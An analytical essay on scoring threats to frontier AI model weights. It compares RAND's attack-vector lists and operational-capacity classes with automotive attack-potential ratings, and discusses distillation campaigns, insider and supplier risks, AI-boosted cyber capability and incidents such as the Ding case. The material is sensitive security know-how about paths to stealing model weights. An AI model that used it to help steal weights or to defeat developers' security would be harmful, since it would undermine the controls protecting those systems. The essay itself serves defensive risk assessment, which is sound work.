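The 2026 report covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, rather than model weights, but it offers a rare look at how a similar exercise turns out when the procedure changes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had 20 participants, ten who attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. The researchers also held eight interviews. The panel was strong on security engineering and management. It included three specialists in human intelligence and three in hardware security, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety.

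A vector had to pass a five-part test:

- it directly helps an attacker reach or learn an insight;
- it is feasible;
- it needs different security measures from other vectors;
- it is absent from the 2024 list or needs changing to fit insights;
- security professionals can clearly tell it apart from the others.

The last condition would help anyone drawing a tree, because overlapping leaves make it hard to see whether two branches share a step. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that running unauthorized code overlaps considerably with other categories, since attackers use it for many other purposes.

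The resulting list has 44 vectors. According to the report, 38 come from the 2024 list and six are new. By name, however, about 30 match, eight of the old vectors are missing, and eight that are not marked as new have no obvious counterpart in the 2024 list. Some of these may be old vectors that the researchers split, merged or renamed. Still, the two lists differ in a good number of their entries, even though they come from the same organisation, use the same nine categories and share two authors. That may reflect the change of asset more than any instability in the method, but it is a reason not to treat either list as a fixed set of leaves.

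The scoring changed more. Participants answered yes or no to whether each vector was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 to 5. Yes-or-no questions are quicker and probably easier to answer consistently. But the result depends on what each person means by "feasible", so the new score reflects how many experts consider an attack feasible more than how likely it is to work. Suppose all 20 participants believe that an attack has a 30% chance of success. It scores 2 on the 2024 scale. On the new scale, it presumably scores 5 if they all consider 30% feasible and 1 if none of them does.

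Participants also judged how well security measures would counter each vector. The researchers calculated "gap scores", which compare the attacker's perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defence. A large gap in the attacker's favour suggested that a security level was too weak, and a gap the other way suggested that it was too strict. Gap scores improve on the 2024 scores in one respect, because the 2024 scores describe only a company with basic security and can't show how much a better defence would help. They are somewhat like the carmakers' targeted attack feasibility, which concerns a component with its protections in place.

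Readers can't compare the old and new scores line by line. The report refers them to Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix is about compartmentalization, and the report's list of tables has no table of scores. The text does describe some results, including high ratings for software supply chain attacks by every class of attacker. In the 2024 list, the two closest vectors scored 1 for amateurs. The different asset, the yes-or-no questions, the new panel or two years of change could each explain the difference.

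The experts' backgrounds also seem to have affected their judgements. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A panel with a different mix might have produced different security levels. As in 2024, the experts agreed much more about the lower levels.

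### Testing one score: distillation

Distillation, which means training a copy on a model's answers, scored low in 2024:

| | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of success | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

It is one of the vectors that Nevo and colleagues expected to change quickly, and there is now public evidence about it. Just Security, a US law and policy site, reports that as early as 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's public interface. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, sent US agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

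The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and that it substantially shortened development and reduced training costs. They also think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

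The advisory does not show whether the experts' score of 2 for OC3 and OC4 is too low. Six companies apparently did this repeatedly for almost two years, and the agencies believe that it worked. However, the score is the chance that one attacker succeeds, and the advisory covers only companies that the agencies caught and considered successful, so we do not know how many others tried and failed. Six successes would be consistent with a score of 2 if 20 companies had tried, each with a 30% chance, but the score would be far too low if only these six had tried.

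Success is also hard to define. The agencies write that the companies extracted "functionalities and capabilities", not weights. A distilled model might be much better than what its maker could have built alone and still fall well short of the original. It is also hard to tell from costs how much the copying helped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one model's final training run. They add that this figure left out earlier research, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

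The advisory is therefore strong evidence that large companies can carry out distillation on a huge scale and that developers should expect it. It is also a reason to recheck the 2024 score before relying on it. It isn't evidence that anyone has stolen these models' weights.

Commentators often blur this difference. Just Security reports that Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called the practice "theft via distillation". *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) treats distillation and model extraction as two names for the same thing. Nevo and colleagues list them separately, and use "model extraction" to mean working out actual weights from a model's answers. Researchers have recovered part of some OpenAI models this way, so extraction belongs in a tree about stolen weights even though it scores only 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3.

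The 2026 list keeps model extraction but no longer has an entry for distillation, perhaps because imitating a model reveals its behaviour more than the know-how behind it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a study of copying a model's "functionality" under extraction, so they may instead have merged the two entries.

It seems better to leave distillation out of a tree whose root is "weights stolen", because most measures that protect the file do nothing to stop someone learning from the model's answers. Including it would still be reasonable, because a developer loses some of its lead whether a rival copies the file or imitates the model.

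Including distillation would also distort the result. If distillation were the easiest branch of an OR node at the root, guarding the weights better would not change the root's rating, so the tree couldn't be used to judge weight security. Distillation fits better in a tree whose root is "a rival gains the model's capabilities", with weight theft and imitation as separate branches.

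## How attacker capability is scored on each scale

Attack potential is a sum of the effort an attack requires, while RAND's scores are estimates of the chance that a given class of attacker succeeds. To convert one into the other, an analyst would have to compare what the attack requires with what the attacker has, and neither scale includes that comparison.

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), an edition of the evaluation handbook that supplied the automotive rating's five factors, applies attack potential to attackers as well as attacks. A product's developer states how capable its likely attackers are, for example experts with specialised equipment. The evaluator then works out the minimum attack potential needed to exploit each flaw. If that exceeds what the assumed attackers have, the flaw is "residual", meaning that it exists but those attackers can't use it. The automotive rating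 keeps only the score for the attack.

### The five factors and RAND's attackers

Each factor has at least a partial counterpart in the definitions of RAND's operational capacities (OC1 to OC5):

| Factor | Closest part of RAND's definitions | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Length of the operation, from several days to years | RAND also counts how many people work on it |
| Specialist expertise | Number of people, their skill and their professions | The top grade covers any team with experts in different fields, up to OC5's 1,000 people |
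| Knowledge of the item | An insider's access to sensitive resources | RAND does not specify what outsiders know about the target |
| Window of opportunity | Access at the start, from none to access built up over decades | RAND does not count targets |
| Equipment | Budget and existing infrastructure | The budget also has to pay for everything else |

Time matches best, since RAND's five durations fall roughly into the five automotive bands. But the automotive factor measures calendar time, which depends on the size of the team. Suppose an attack takes 100 person-months of work. One person would need more than eight years, which scores 19 points. If 100 people could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in a month, which scores 1. Few tasks divide that neatly, but an analyst still can't score elapsed time without assuming how many people the attacker has.

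RAND's descriptions of expertise match the automotive grades well for weak attackers but poorly for strong ones. An OC5 operation has people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, and the automotive scale has no grade for that. The professions RAND lists also include human intelligence and physical operations, whereas the Common Criteria rules for smart cards give technical fields such as cryptography and reverse engineering as examples of expertise.

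Knowledge of the item depends mostly on the defender, because its grades describe how closely an organisation guards the information. An insider may already have information that would add 7 or 11 points to an outsider's score.

### Willingness and legal cover

RAND's experts counted an attack as likely to succeed only if the attacker would be willing to carry it out. The Common Criteria handbook calls attack potential "a function of expertise, resources and motivation", but motivation isn't one of the five factors. In Common Criteria, motivation can refer to the likelihood of an attack, the value of the asset, or the expertise and resources an attacker is prepared to commit. Motivation is difficult to convert into a probability except at the extremes, and the value of an asset is subjective. Valuing the asset would be hard for AI developers, given the disagreement over what stolen weights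 are worth.

The automotive score is easier to interpret because it leaves out willingness and reflects only the effort required. But two attacks with the same requirements get the same score, even if one could start a war.

None of the five factors covers legal protection. OC4 and OC5 attackers can rely on their state for legal protection and help intercepting communications. A criminal group may be unable to buy these at any price. An analyst could reflect some of this in the scores for equipment or the window of opportunity, but the published grades don't include it.

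### Where the automotive scale stops distinguishing attacks

The highest possible total is 57, and any total of 25 or more means very low feasibility. The table below shows how easily a demanding attack reaches that rating. Its totals are sums of the published points, using the time scale from Pickford and colleagues, and are not ratings of any RAND vector. Every row is for an attack that needs multiple experts and several kinds of bespoke equipment, with knowledge and window of opportunity scored at 0.

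| Time needed | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 4 | 8 | 9 | 21 | Low |
| Up to 3 years | 10 | 8 | 9 | 27 | Very low |
| More than 3 years | 19 | 8 | 9 | 36 | Very low |

An attack that needs a year of work, which an OC4 operation can provide, therefore gets the same grade as one that needs the many years available to OC5. Even the six-month attack would rate very low if it required confidential information, which adds 7 points. On the time scale in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, the six-month attack would total 34 without those 7 points.

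The "very low" grade also covers much smaller efforts. For example, Pickford and colleagues' attack on a vehicle control unit scores 31, although it needs only one expert and less than a month. Researchers had already demonstrated this attack, even though Pickford and colleagues describe a very low rating as "highly challenging, if not nearly impossible".

The five factors allow 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,280 combinations of grades, of which 632 (49%) rate very low. Some combinations are more common in practice than others.

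Comparing the totals instead of the grades would help less than it seems, because expertise and equipment are at their maximum in all three rows of the table. The last two rows differ only in time, so the nine-point difference between their totals does not reflect OC5's larger team or more advanced skills.

This matters little to carmakers, who mainly need to know which attacks are easy enough to require action, but it matters more to an AI developer deciding whether to prepare for a state's ordinary operations or its top-priority ones. RAND's classes separate those two cases, although its scores can't rank the many attack vectors that share the top score for OC5.

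### What an attack costs a state that is already prepared

Nevo and colleagues argue that a common measure of feasibility, the cost of an attack from scratch, is misleading for states. Their example is a price of $500,000 to buy or develop a way to attack the Chrome browser. States maintain such capabilities and can use them many times, so the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more operation, is much lower than the full cost.

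For example, if a state spent $500,000 developing a tool and used it in ten operations, the development cost would average $50,000 per operation. An eleventh operation would add no development cost. Nevo and colleagues cite press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. These figures make it plausible that states spread their costs over many operations, but they don't establish the marginal cost of any particular attack. Reuse is also limited because each operation gives defenders a chance to discover the tool and repair the flaw it exploits.

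Attack potential has the same problem if the analyst scores the effort of someone starting from nothing. A state that already has the equipment, staff and access needs much less additional effort than that, so the total makes the developer look safer than it is.

### Published recalibrations

Supporters of attack potential can reply that its points were never meant to suit every technology. The Common Criteria handbook calls its values "not mathematically proven" and tells evaluators they may need to adjust them for particular technologies and environments. Smart card specialists have done this, and their rules appear in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The February 2025 version is marked as a draft, though the European Cybersecurity Certification Group endorsed it that March.

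The smart-card rules change the handbook's method in several ways:

- They score the work of devising an attack, called identification, separately from repeating it on another card, called exploitation. The final score is the sum of both.
- They replace the window of opportunity with the number of cards an attacker needs.
- They divide time more finely, starting at less than an hour. The longest numbered band is "over four months".
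- They add a grade for information that only a few individuals know.
- They use price as the main guide to equipment. Items up to €10,000 are standard, those between €10,000 and €200,000 are specialised, and more expensive ones are bespoke.

GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips, also uses this method to rate attacks. A second recalibration, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), has its own table and ranges, and its factors include both the number of samples and the window of opportunity.

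Scoring identification and exploitation separately partly answers the objection about marginal cost. Exploitation is scored as if another attacker had already worked out the method and written instructions, so the score comes closer to measuring what one more attack would require. The rules also set a point after which a card no longer earns points for the time or expertise needed to first develop a new type of attack.

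However, the certification body decides when that point has come, and it can do so only for attacks it knows about. If a state kept its tools secret, the defender would still get points for development work that the state finished years ago. The final rating still includes the identification score, so it does not measure marginal cost alone.

The new numbers also don't solve the problem at the top of the scale. The highest numbers in each row of the final smart-card table add up to 76, but the top grade starts at 31, so all scores from 31 up get the same grade. A €300,000 machine and a €300 million one would both count as bespoke. The time scale is divided more finely at the short end, which suits laboratories that rarely spend more than three months attacking a product, but analysts of weight theft would need the finer divisions at the long end.

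An attack can arguably be ignored if it takes too long to be useful. The smart-card rules call such an attack "not practical". Extracting a card's key in a week achieves nothing if the issuer deactivates lost cards within days, but a key shared by a whole system may still be valuable after a year. If a model's weights lose most of their value when better models appear, a three-year attack on them may be pointless. But a state could spend those years gaining access to the developer, then steal whichever model is newest.

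Smart-card specialists can calibrate their scores because laboratories attack real products and discuss the results. The evaluator has to justify each score, the developer can challenge it, and the certification body settles any disagreement. Nobody appears to have published a recalibration for weight theft, and it would be difficult to produce one in the same way because AI developers cannot give laboratories copies of their organisations to attack, and the most capable attackers keep their methods secret.

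### Two ways to set a target for defence

Both approaches also provide targets. Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) specifies how much effort an attack path should require once protections are in place. A RAND security level is defined by the attackers a whole system should stop.

A developer could reach TAF 3, the highest target, on every path it knew about and still not reach a particular security level. TAF 3 requires only 25 points. The control-unit attack would score 31, yet it needs fewer people and less time than an OC3 crime syndicate has. The developer would have to check separately whether a syndicate or a state could meet each path's requirements.

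Common Criteria evaluations state the target as the attack potential that a product must resist, so the same scale describes both the attacker and the attack. At the most demanding level, a product must resist attackers with high attack potential, so only someone "beyond high" could exploit any remaining flaws. "Beyond high" has no upper limit, so it would not separate OC4 from OC5 either.

The targets also give defenders different amounts of freedom. Lightman presents TAF as giving suppliers flexibility, whereas Nevo and colleagues deliberately suggest specific measures. They argue that organisations left to define their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security needs. That may be acceptable when a company risks only its own money, but a stolen frontier model could harm many other people. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list can distract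 an organisation from its particular needs, and they do not intend their benchmarks as a compliance standard.

TAF is easier to check on paper because a reviewer can rescore each attack path. A reviewer can also check whether a developer has the measures in a RAND benchmark, but having them doesn't prove that they would stop the attackers named in the security level's definition. For weight theft, the goals that define RAND's security levels are more relevant. TAF would be more useful for specifying individual components, provided that nobody treats TAF 3 as protection against states.

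### What expertise means when AI supplies it

The smart-card rules define expertise by what an attacker can do. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure, while an expert can implement a newly published attack or devise a new one. If an AI model can do the expert's work, the attack may not require a human expert.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

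The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, however, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models already were too.

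*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with several steps. This is relevant to weight theft because RAND's scores leave out the skill of combining attacks. But simulated networks have no suspicious staff or guarded buildings, and expertise in recruiting an insider is very different from expertise in software.

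AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. If capabilities double every 4.7 months, they grow almost sixfold in a year, so RAND's 2024 judgements about what amateurs can do are probably well out of date for software attacks.

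AI could lower an attack's automotive score by letting a layman do an expert's work. That would remove 6 points, enough to move an attack from 20 (low feasibility) to 14 (medium). AI may also save time. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks. The same reduction in an attack's elapsed time would lower its score for that factor from 10 to 1. This is one company's estimate of its own testing, so it doesn't show that attackers would save as much.

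At the top of the point scale, even a large change in points could leave the rating unchanged. An attack that fell from 31 points to 25 because it no longer needed an expert would still rate very low. A developer that recorded only the rating would not notice that many more people could now attempt the attack.

The missing expertise might be counted under another factor. ENISA's smart-card rules include online services in equipment, which would seem to cover a rented AI model. They also let evaluators rate complex software written for an attack either as bespoke equipment or by the time and expertise behind it. But a widely available AI model is neither bespoke nor necessarily expensive, so counting it as equipment could make the attack's total score much lower. Restricting access to the best models would keep the score higher, but perhaps not for long. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies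 of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believe offensive AI can be confined to well-meaning users.

RAND's definitions are easier to apply to attacks that use AI, because they compare an operation with a certain number of skilled people, whether or not it employs them. One person whose AI tools matched ten experienced professionals would meet part of the definition of OC3. That person might still lack a syndicate's infrastructure or an insider's access, so AI could raise an attacker's expertise by several classes without raising their other capabilities.

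Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the results may depend heavily on how well people direct the models and validate their findings. The expertise score might therefore come to measure those skills more than the ability to write an attack by hand. Until then, an analyst has to state which AI models the attacker can use, because an attack that needs an expert today may not need one when a better model appears.

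## Incident records: where insiders and suppliers fit

An employee, contractor or hosting company that already has access to a model's weights may need little expertise, whether from people or from AI, to steal them. An analyst drawing an attack tree has to decide whether to treat "insider" and "supplier" as branches, which are ways of reaching the goal, or as attackers' starting positions, which change the difficulty of many branches at once.

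### The employee who knows the combination

Schneier's patent includes both insiders and suppliers in its attack tree for opening a safe. Bribing someone who knows the combination costs $60,000, and persuading the installer to install the safe badly costs $100,000. An outsider would have to pay for either, so they are ordinary branches. If the attacker is an employee who knows the combination, the branches stay the same and only the leaf values change. Learning the combination then costs nothing, so the minimum cost of opening the safe falls from $10,000 to zero.

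An analyst may well need to model both an employee recruited by an outsider and an employee who acts alone. In the first case, the recruitment and the employee's later actions must both succeed, so they belong under an AND node. The second case has no recruitment step and needs a separate set of leaf values.

Mixing the two versions leads the analyst to misjudge the attack's difficulty. If the analyst rates the later steps as easy because an insider could do them, but leaves out recruiting that insider, the attack looks easier for an outsider than it is. If the tree has only the recruitment branch, it overstates the difficulty for an employee who needs no persuading. Recruitment can also help with several branches, so the analyst has to record it as one shared step.

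"Insider" also covers people whose access differs too much for a single set of leaf values. Nevo and colleagues give the example of a senior member of the research team, who has significant access to sensitive resources. A recruiter or a receptionist is an insider too, but may have no more access to the weights than a stranger.

Suppliers complicate the tree further because some of them hold their own copy of the weights. An attacker can steal that copy without approaching the developer, so the analyst needs a second tree that covers the supplier's staff, computers and premises.

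### Insiders on RAND's list

RAND treats insiders both as branches and as a kind of attacker. The branches are the five human intelligence vectors:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion (coercing an employee with threats) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting one's own person hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
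| Organisational leverage (pressure on the company itself) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Bribery and extortion score the same for OC3 as for OC4, so the experts thought criminals could corrupt an employee about as reliably as an ordinary state operation could. But placing a candidate scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, perhaps because it takes patience and a convincing false career.

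OC3 includes insiders as a type of attacker, alongside crime syndicates. The experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed partly supported this placement, since they saw insider threats as part of many of the nine categories, not only human intelligence. Someone with a badge and a password already has an advantage in physical access, credentials and much else.

RAND grouped insiders with syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, which makes sense if the classes are meant to help a developer decide how much security to build. Some measures also work against both. Nevo and colleagues note that reducing the risk from employees also reduces the risk from outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices.

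The grouping makes the scores harder to use, though, because the table doesn't show whether an OC3 score describes an insider or a syndicate. Direct physical access to sensitive systems scores 1 for OC2 and 3 for both OC3 and OC4. Bringing in a malicious portable device scores 2 for OC2 and 4 for both OC3 and OC4. Insiders probably account for these jumps because they are already in the building, but the table doesn't confirm this. A developer therefore can't use the OC3 column to judge how exposed it is to its own staff.

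Another problem is the rule that each class can do everything the classes below it can. Taken literally, the rule gives every OC4 operation at least an insider's access. A state that has not recruited anyone lacks that access, and an analyst using the OC4 scores can't tell whether they already include recruitment.

Grouping insiders with syndicates also affects the security levels. SL2 is meant to stop OC2 attackers, so its threat model excludes insiders, although Nevo and colleagues call them "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level. A developer could meet SL2 and still be vulnerable to its own employees. At SL3, the measures against insiders and syndicates overlap only partly, so a developer that falls short of SL3 could lack protection against either group.

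Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". This doesn't establish whether the gap concerns criminals, employees or both. Anthropic has partly clarified its own case by acknowledging in its August 2026 risk report, according to Mehta, that its measures were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced techniques.

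Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening controls on the supply chain and restricting employees' access to sensitive information. The last two concern suppliers and insiders. Mehta adds that such measures could slow model development, which may help explain why companies have not simply adopted them.

### How the automotive factors treat an insider

Carmakers deal with attacks on cars by their legitimate users, such as owners who have an engine reprogrammed. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* gives owners a score of 0 for the window of opportunity, compared with 4 for an attacker in a workshop and 10 for a stranger. Owners have plenty of access but usually little inside knowledge, because manufacturers keep their designs confidential.

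The threat catalogue in UN Regulation No. 155, the vehicle approval rule, lists abuse of privileges by staff as one way to attack the servers that support vehicles, alongside unauthorised access over the internet and unauthorised physical access. An attack tree based on the catalogue would therefore have a branch for employees, but the catalogue does not rate how feasible this attack is.

To get a rating, an analyst has to fit the employee into the five factors. The table below does this with the published points and the time scale from Pickford and colleagues. It does not describe any particular attack. In every row, the attack takes up to a month and requires one expert, specialised equipment and strictly confidential information.

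| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with difficult access | 1 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 32 | Very low |
| Insider, knowledge scored by how secret it is | 1 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 4 | 22 | Low |
| Insider, knowledge scored as already in hand | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |

The last two rows describe the same person. The grades for knowledge refer to how closely an organisation guards the information, which supports a score of 11. But the score is supposed to measure the effort an attack needs, and an employee makes no effort to learn what they already know, which supports a score of 0. The second reading seems better for an insider. Analysts need to apply the same reading to every path and record which one they chose, because the choice moves the rating by two grades.

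Knowledge and access together can contribute up to 21 points. The top of the high band (13) and the bottom of the very low band (25) are only 12 points apart, so an insider who has both knowledge and access can move a path from the least feasible grade to the most feasible. A manufacturer that rated only outsiders would miss this.

The automotive factors have no obvious place for some of the main defences against insiders. SL3, for example, requires more than one person to authorise sensitive actions. An attack tree can represent this rule with an AND node, because an employee would also need a colleague's cooperation. In the automotive score, an analyst might put the rule under the window of opportunity, but it does not appear in any of the published grades. The score also leaves out the employee's fear of prosecution, which may be considerable because the company knows who its employees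 are.

### The Ding case

The best-known criminal case against an insider at a frontier developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, gives the prosecutors' account.

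Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to a personal account. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding another. He told potential investors that an adapted copy of Google's technology would make it possible to build an AI supercomputer. In December 2023 he downloaded the documents to a personal computer, and he resigned less than two weeks later.

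The documents Ding took described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train and run large models. The press release does not mention model weights. Taking information about this hardware and software belongs in a different attack tree from one whose root is "weights stolen".

In August 2026, after the verdict, trial judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the seven convictions for theft of trade secrets, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years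 of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

An analyst recording the case in January would probably have classified it as espionage for a state. Since August, the court record has supported a simpler description, that an employee stole documents to help a business. In RAND's terms, this moves the case from roughly OC4 to OC3, although the theft itself is the same. Chhabria's ruling concerned what prosecutors could prove about Ding's intentions, so it does not establish that no government would have benefited. Any count of state and insider attacks depends on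 such rulings and on when the count was made.

The case supports RAND's description of insiders as people with fewer resources than a syndicate but much better access. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet the theft went on for about 11 months. An attacker without legitimate access would surely have needed to be more competent.

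This case is much weaker evidence about weights. Even at a generous megabyte per page, 2,000 pages come to two gigabytes, while a frontier model fills several terabytes, over a thousand times as much. Nevo and colleagues argue that this size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. They also note that many more people need to know a model's architecture than need its weights, and that an engineer could carry the architecture out in their head, which would be impossible with the weights. An employee who can take documents unnoticed may therefore have no practical way of taking the weights, so a feasibility rating for one theft shouldn't be applied to the other.

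### Weights that have already escaped

Neither of the two leaks that RAND cites involved breaking into a developer. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and within two weeks somebody had posted a copy online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from Mistral also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. He also called the model old, which may be why RAND qualifies its count of two leaks of leading models with "arguably".

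In both leaks, the people who passed on the files apparently had legitimate copies but did not work for the developer, so neither leak fits neatly under "insider". In an attack tree, both leaks belong with the second safe, because the weights had already left the developer's own systems. An insider programme at Meta would not have affected what an outside researcher did with a copy.

The breach that Fireworks AI disclosed in November 2026 is closer to theft by intrusion. Fireworks runs models for other companies, so the intruders reached its customers' incomplete weights through a supplier, however good the customers' own security was.

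In all three cases, someone other than the developer held the weights. Outside copies may be the weakest point, but this list includes only incidents that became public. LLaMA and the Mistral model became known because somebody published them, and the Fireworks breach because the company disclosed it. A theft from a developer's own servers would not appear here if the thief kept quiet.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft, and that still seems to hold a year later. A few news searches up to 5 December 2026 found no confirmed theft of frontier weights by intrusion, but they were too few to rule out an obscure report.

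In September 2026, International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Hacktron AI had reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. The incident was a test that reached code rather than a theft of weights, but it shows that outsiders could get partway into a frontier developer's systems in 2026. Under RAND's definition, it would count as a successful attack only if it brought the researchers closer to the weights, which the report does not establish.

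### Suppliers as a way in

RAND has three vectors for supply chains and lists a fourth, for machine learning (ML) supplies such as software made specifically for AI, among the AI-specific attacks:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code and infrastructure built into its own software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
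| Vendors (outside companies) with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The ML vector has the same scores as the first two in every column. The line between them is unclear, because ML software from outside is also code that the developer builds into its own systems. This matters when an analyst combines their scores. For OC3, three vectors score 4, a 60% to 80% chance of success each. The chance that at least one succeeds would be at least about 94% if they were independent, but still 60% to 80% if they were three names for one attack.

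Compromising a supplier's product works like the corrupt installer in Schneier's tree. It is a branch because the attacker has to carry it out, and other steps usually remain. One compromise can also be used against many targets, because a supplier sells the same product to many customers. A state might compromise a product for another purpose and only later notice that an AI developer uses it. For that attacker, the supplier is then a starting position, and the step takes almost no extra effort.

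ISO/SAE 21434 approaches suppliers from the opposite side, as partners in the defence. A carmaker evaluates whether a possible supplier is capable of doing the security work. The two companies then sign a cybersecurity interface agreement, which sets out:

- who is the contact for security at each company;
- which security activities each of them will carry out;
- what information and documents they will share;
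- when the work is due and when support for the component ends.

They also have to agree who will deal with weaknesses found later. The same contract can include a targeted attack feasibility. The standard treats off-the-shelf components, including open-source software, differently. The company that uses the component collects its security documentation and decides whether the component is suitable.

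The agreement specifies who has to do the work, which RAND's list doesn't, but it offers little help in finding the ways an attacker could come through the supplier. RAND's benchmarks are somewhere between the two. At SL1, a developer checks that software is reputable before using it. At SL2, it reviews the security of its vendors and suppliers. At SL3, the security of the whole supply chain has to match the developer's own, and Nevo and colleagues extend this requirement to the air conditioners.

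An AI developer could borrow the interface agreement most easily for vendors with access to its information, because it has a contract with them and can set conditions. This would be harder with services and equipment, because a carmaker often orders a part to its own specification, whereas an AI developer may rent computers from a larger cloud company that offers everyone similar terms. Open-source code has no supplier to sign an agreement. A contract therefore helps least with the two supply-chain vectors that have the higher scores.

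### Fifty thousand people who were not employees

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes problems with the outside companies that supply people to rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at these companies had used its models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, beyond their assigned work. The unauthorised access lasted several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

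The incident led to unauthorised use, but nobody took weights, reached customers' data or breached Anthropic's core networks. It would not count as a successful attack under RAND's definition, so it neither supports nor contradicts the OC3 score of 2 for vendors with access to information. This account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and the company had little reason to exaggerate the incident's severity.

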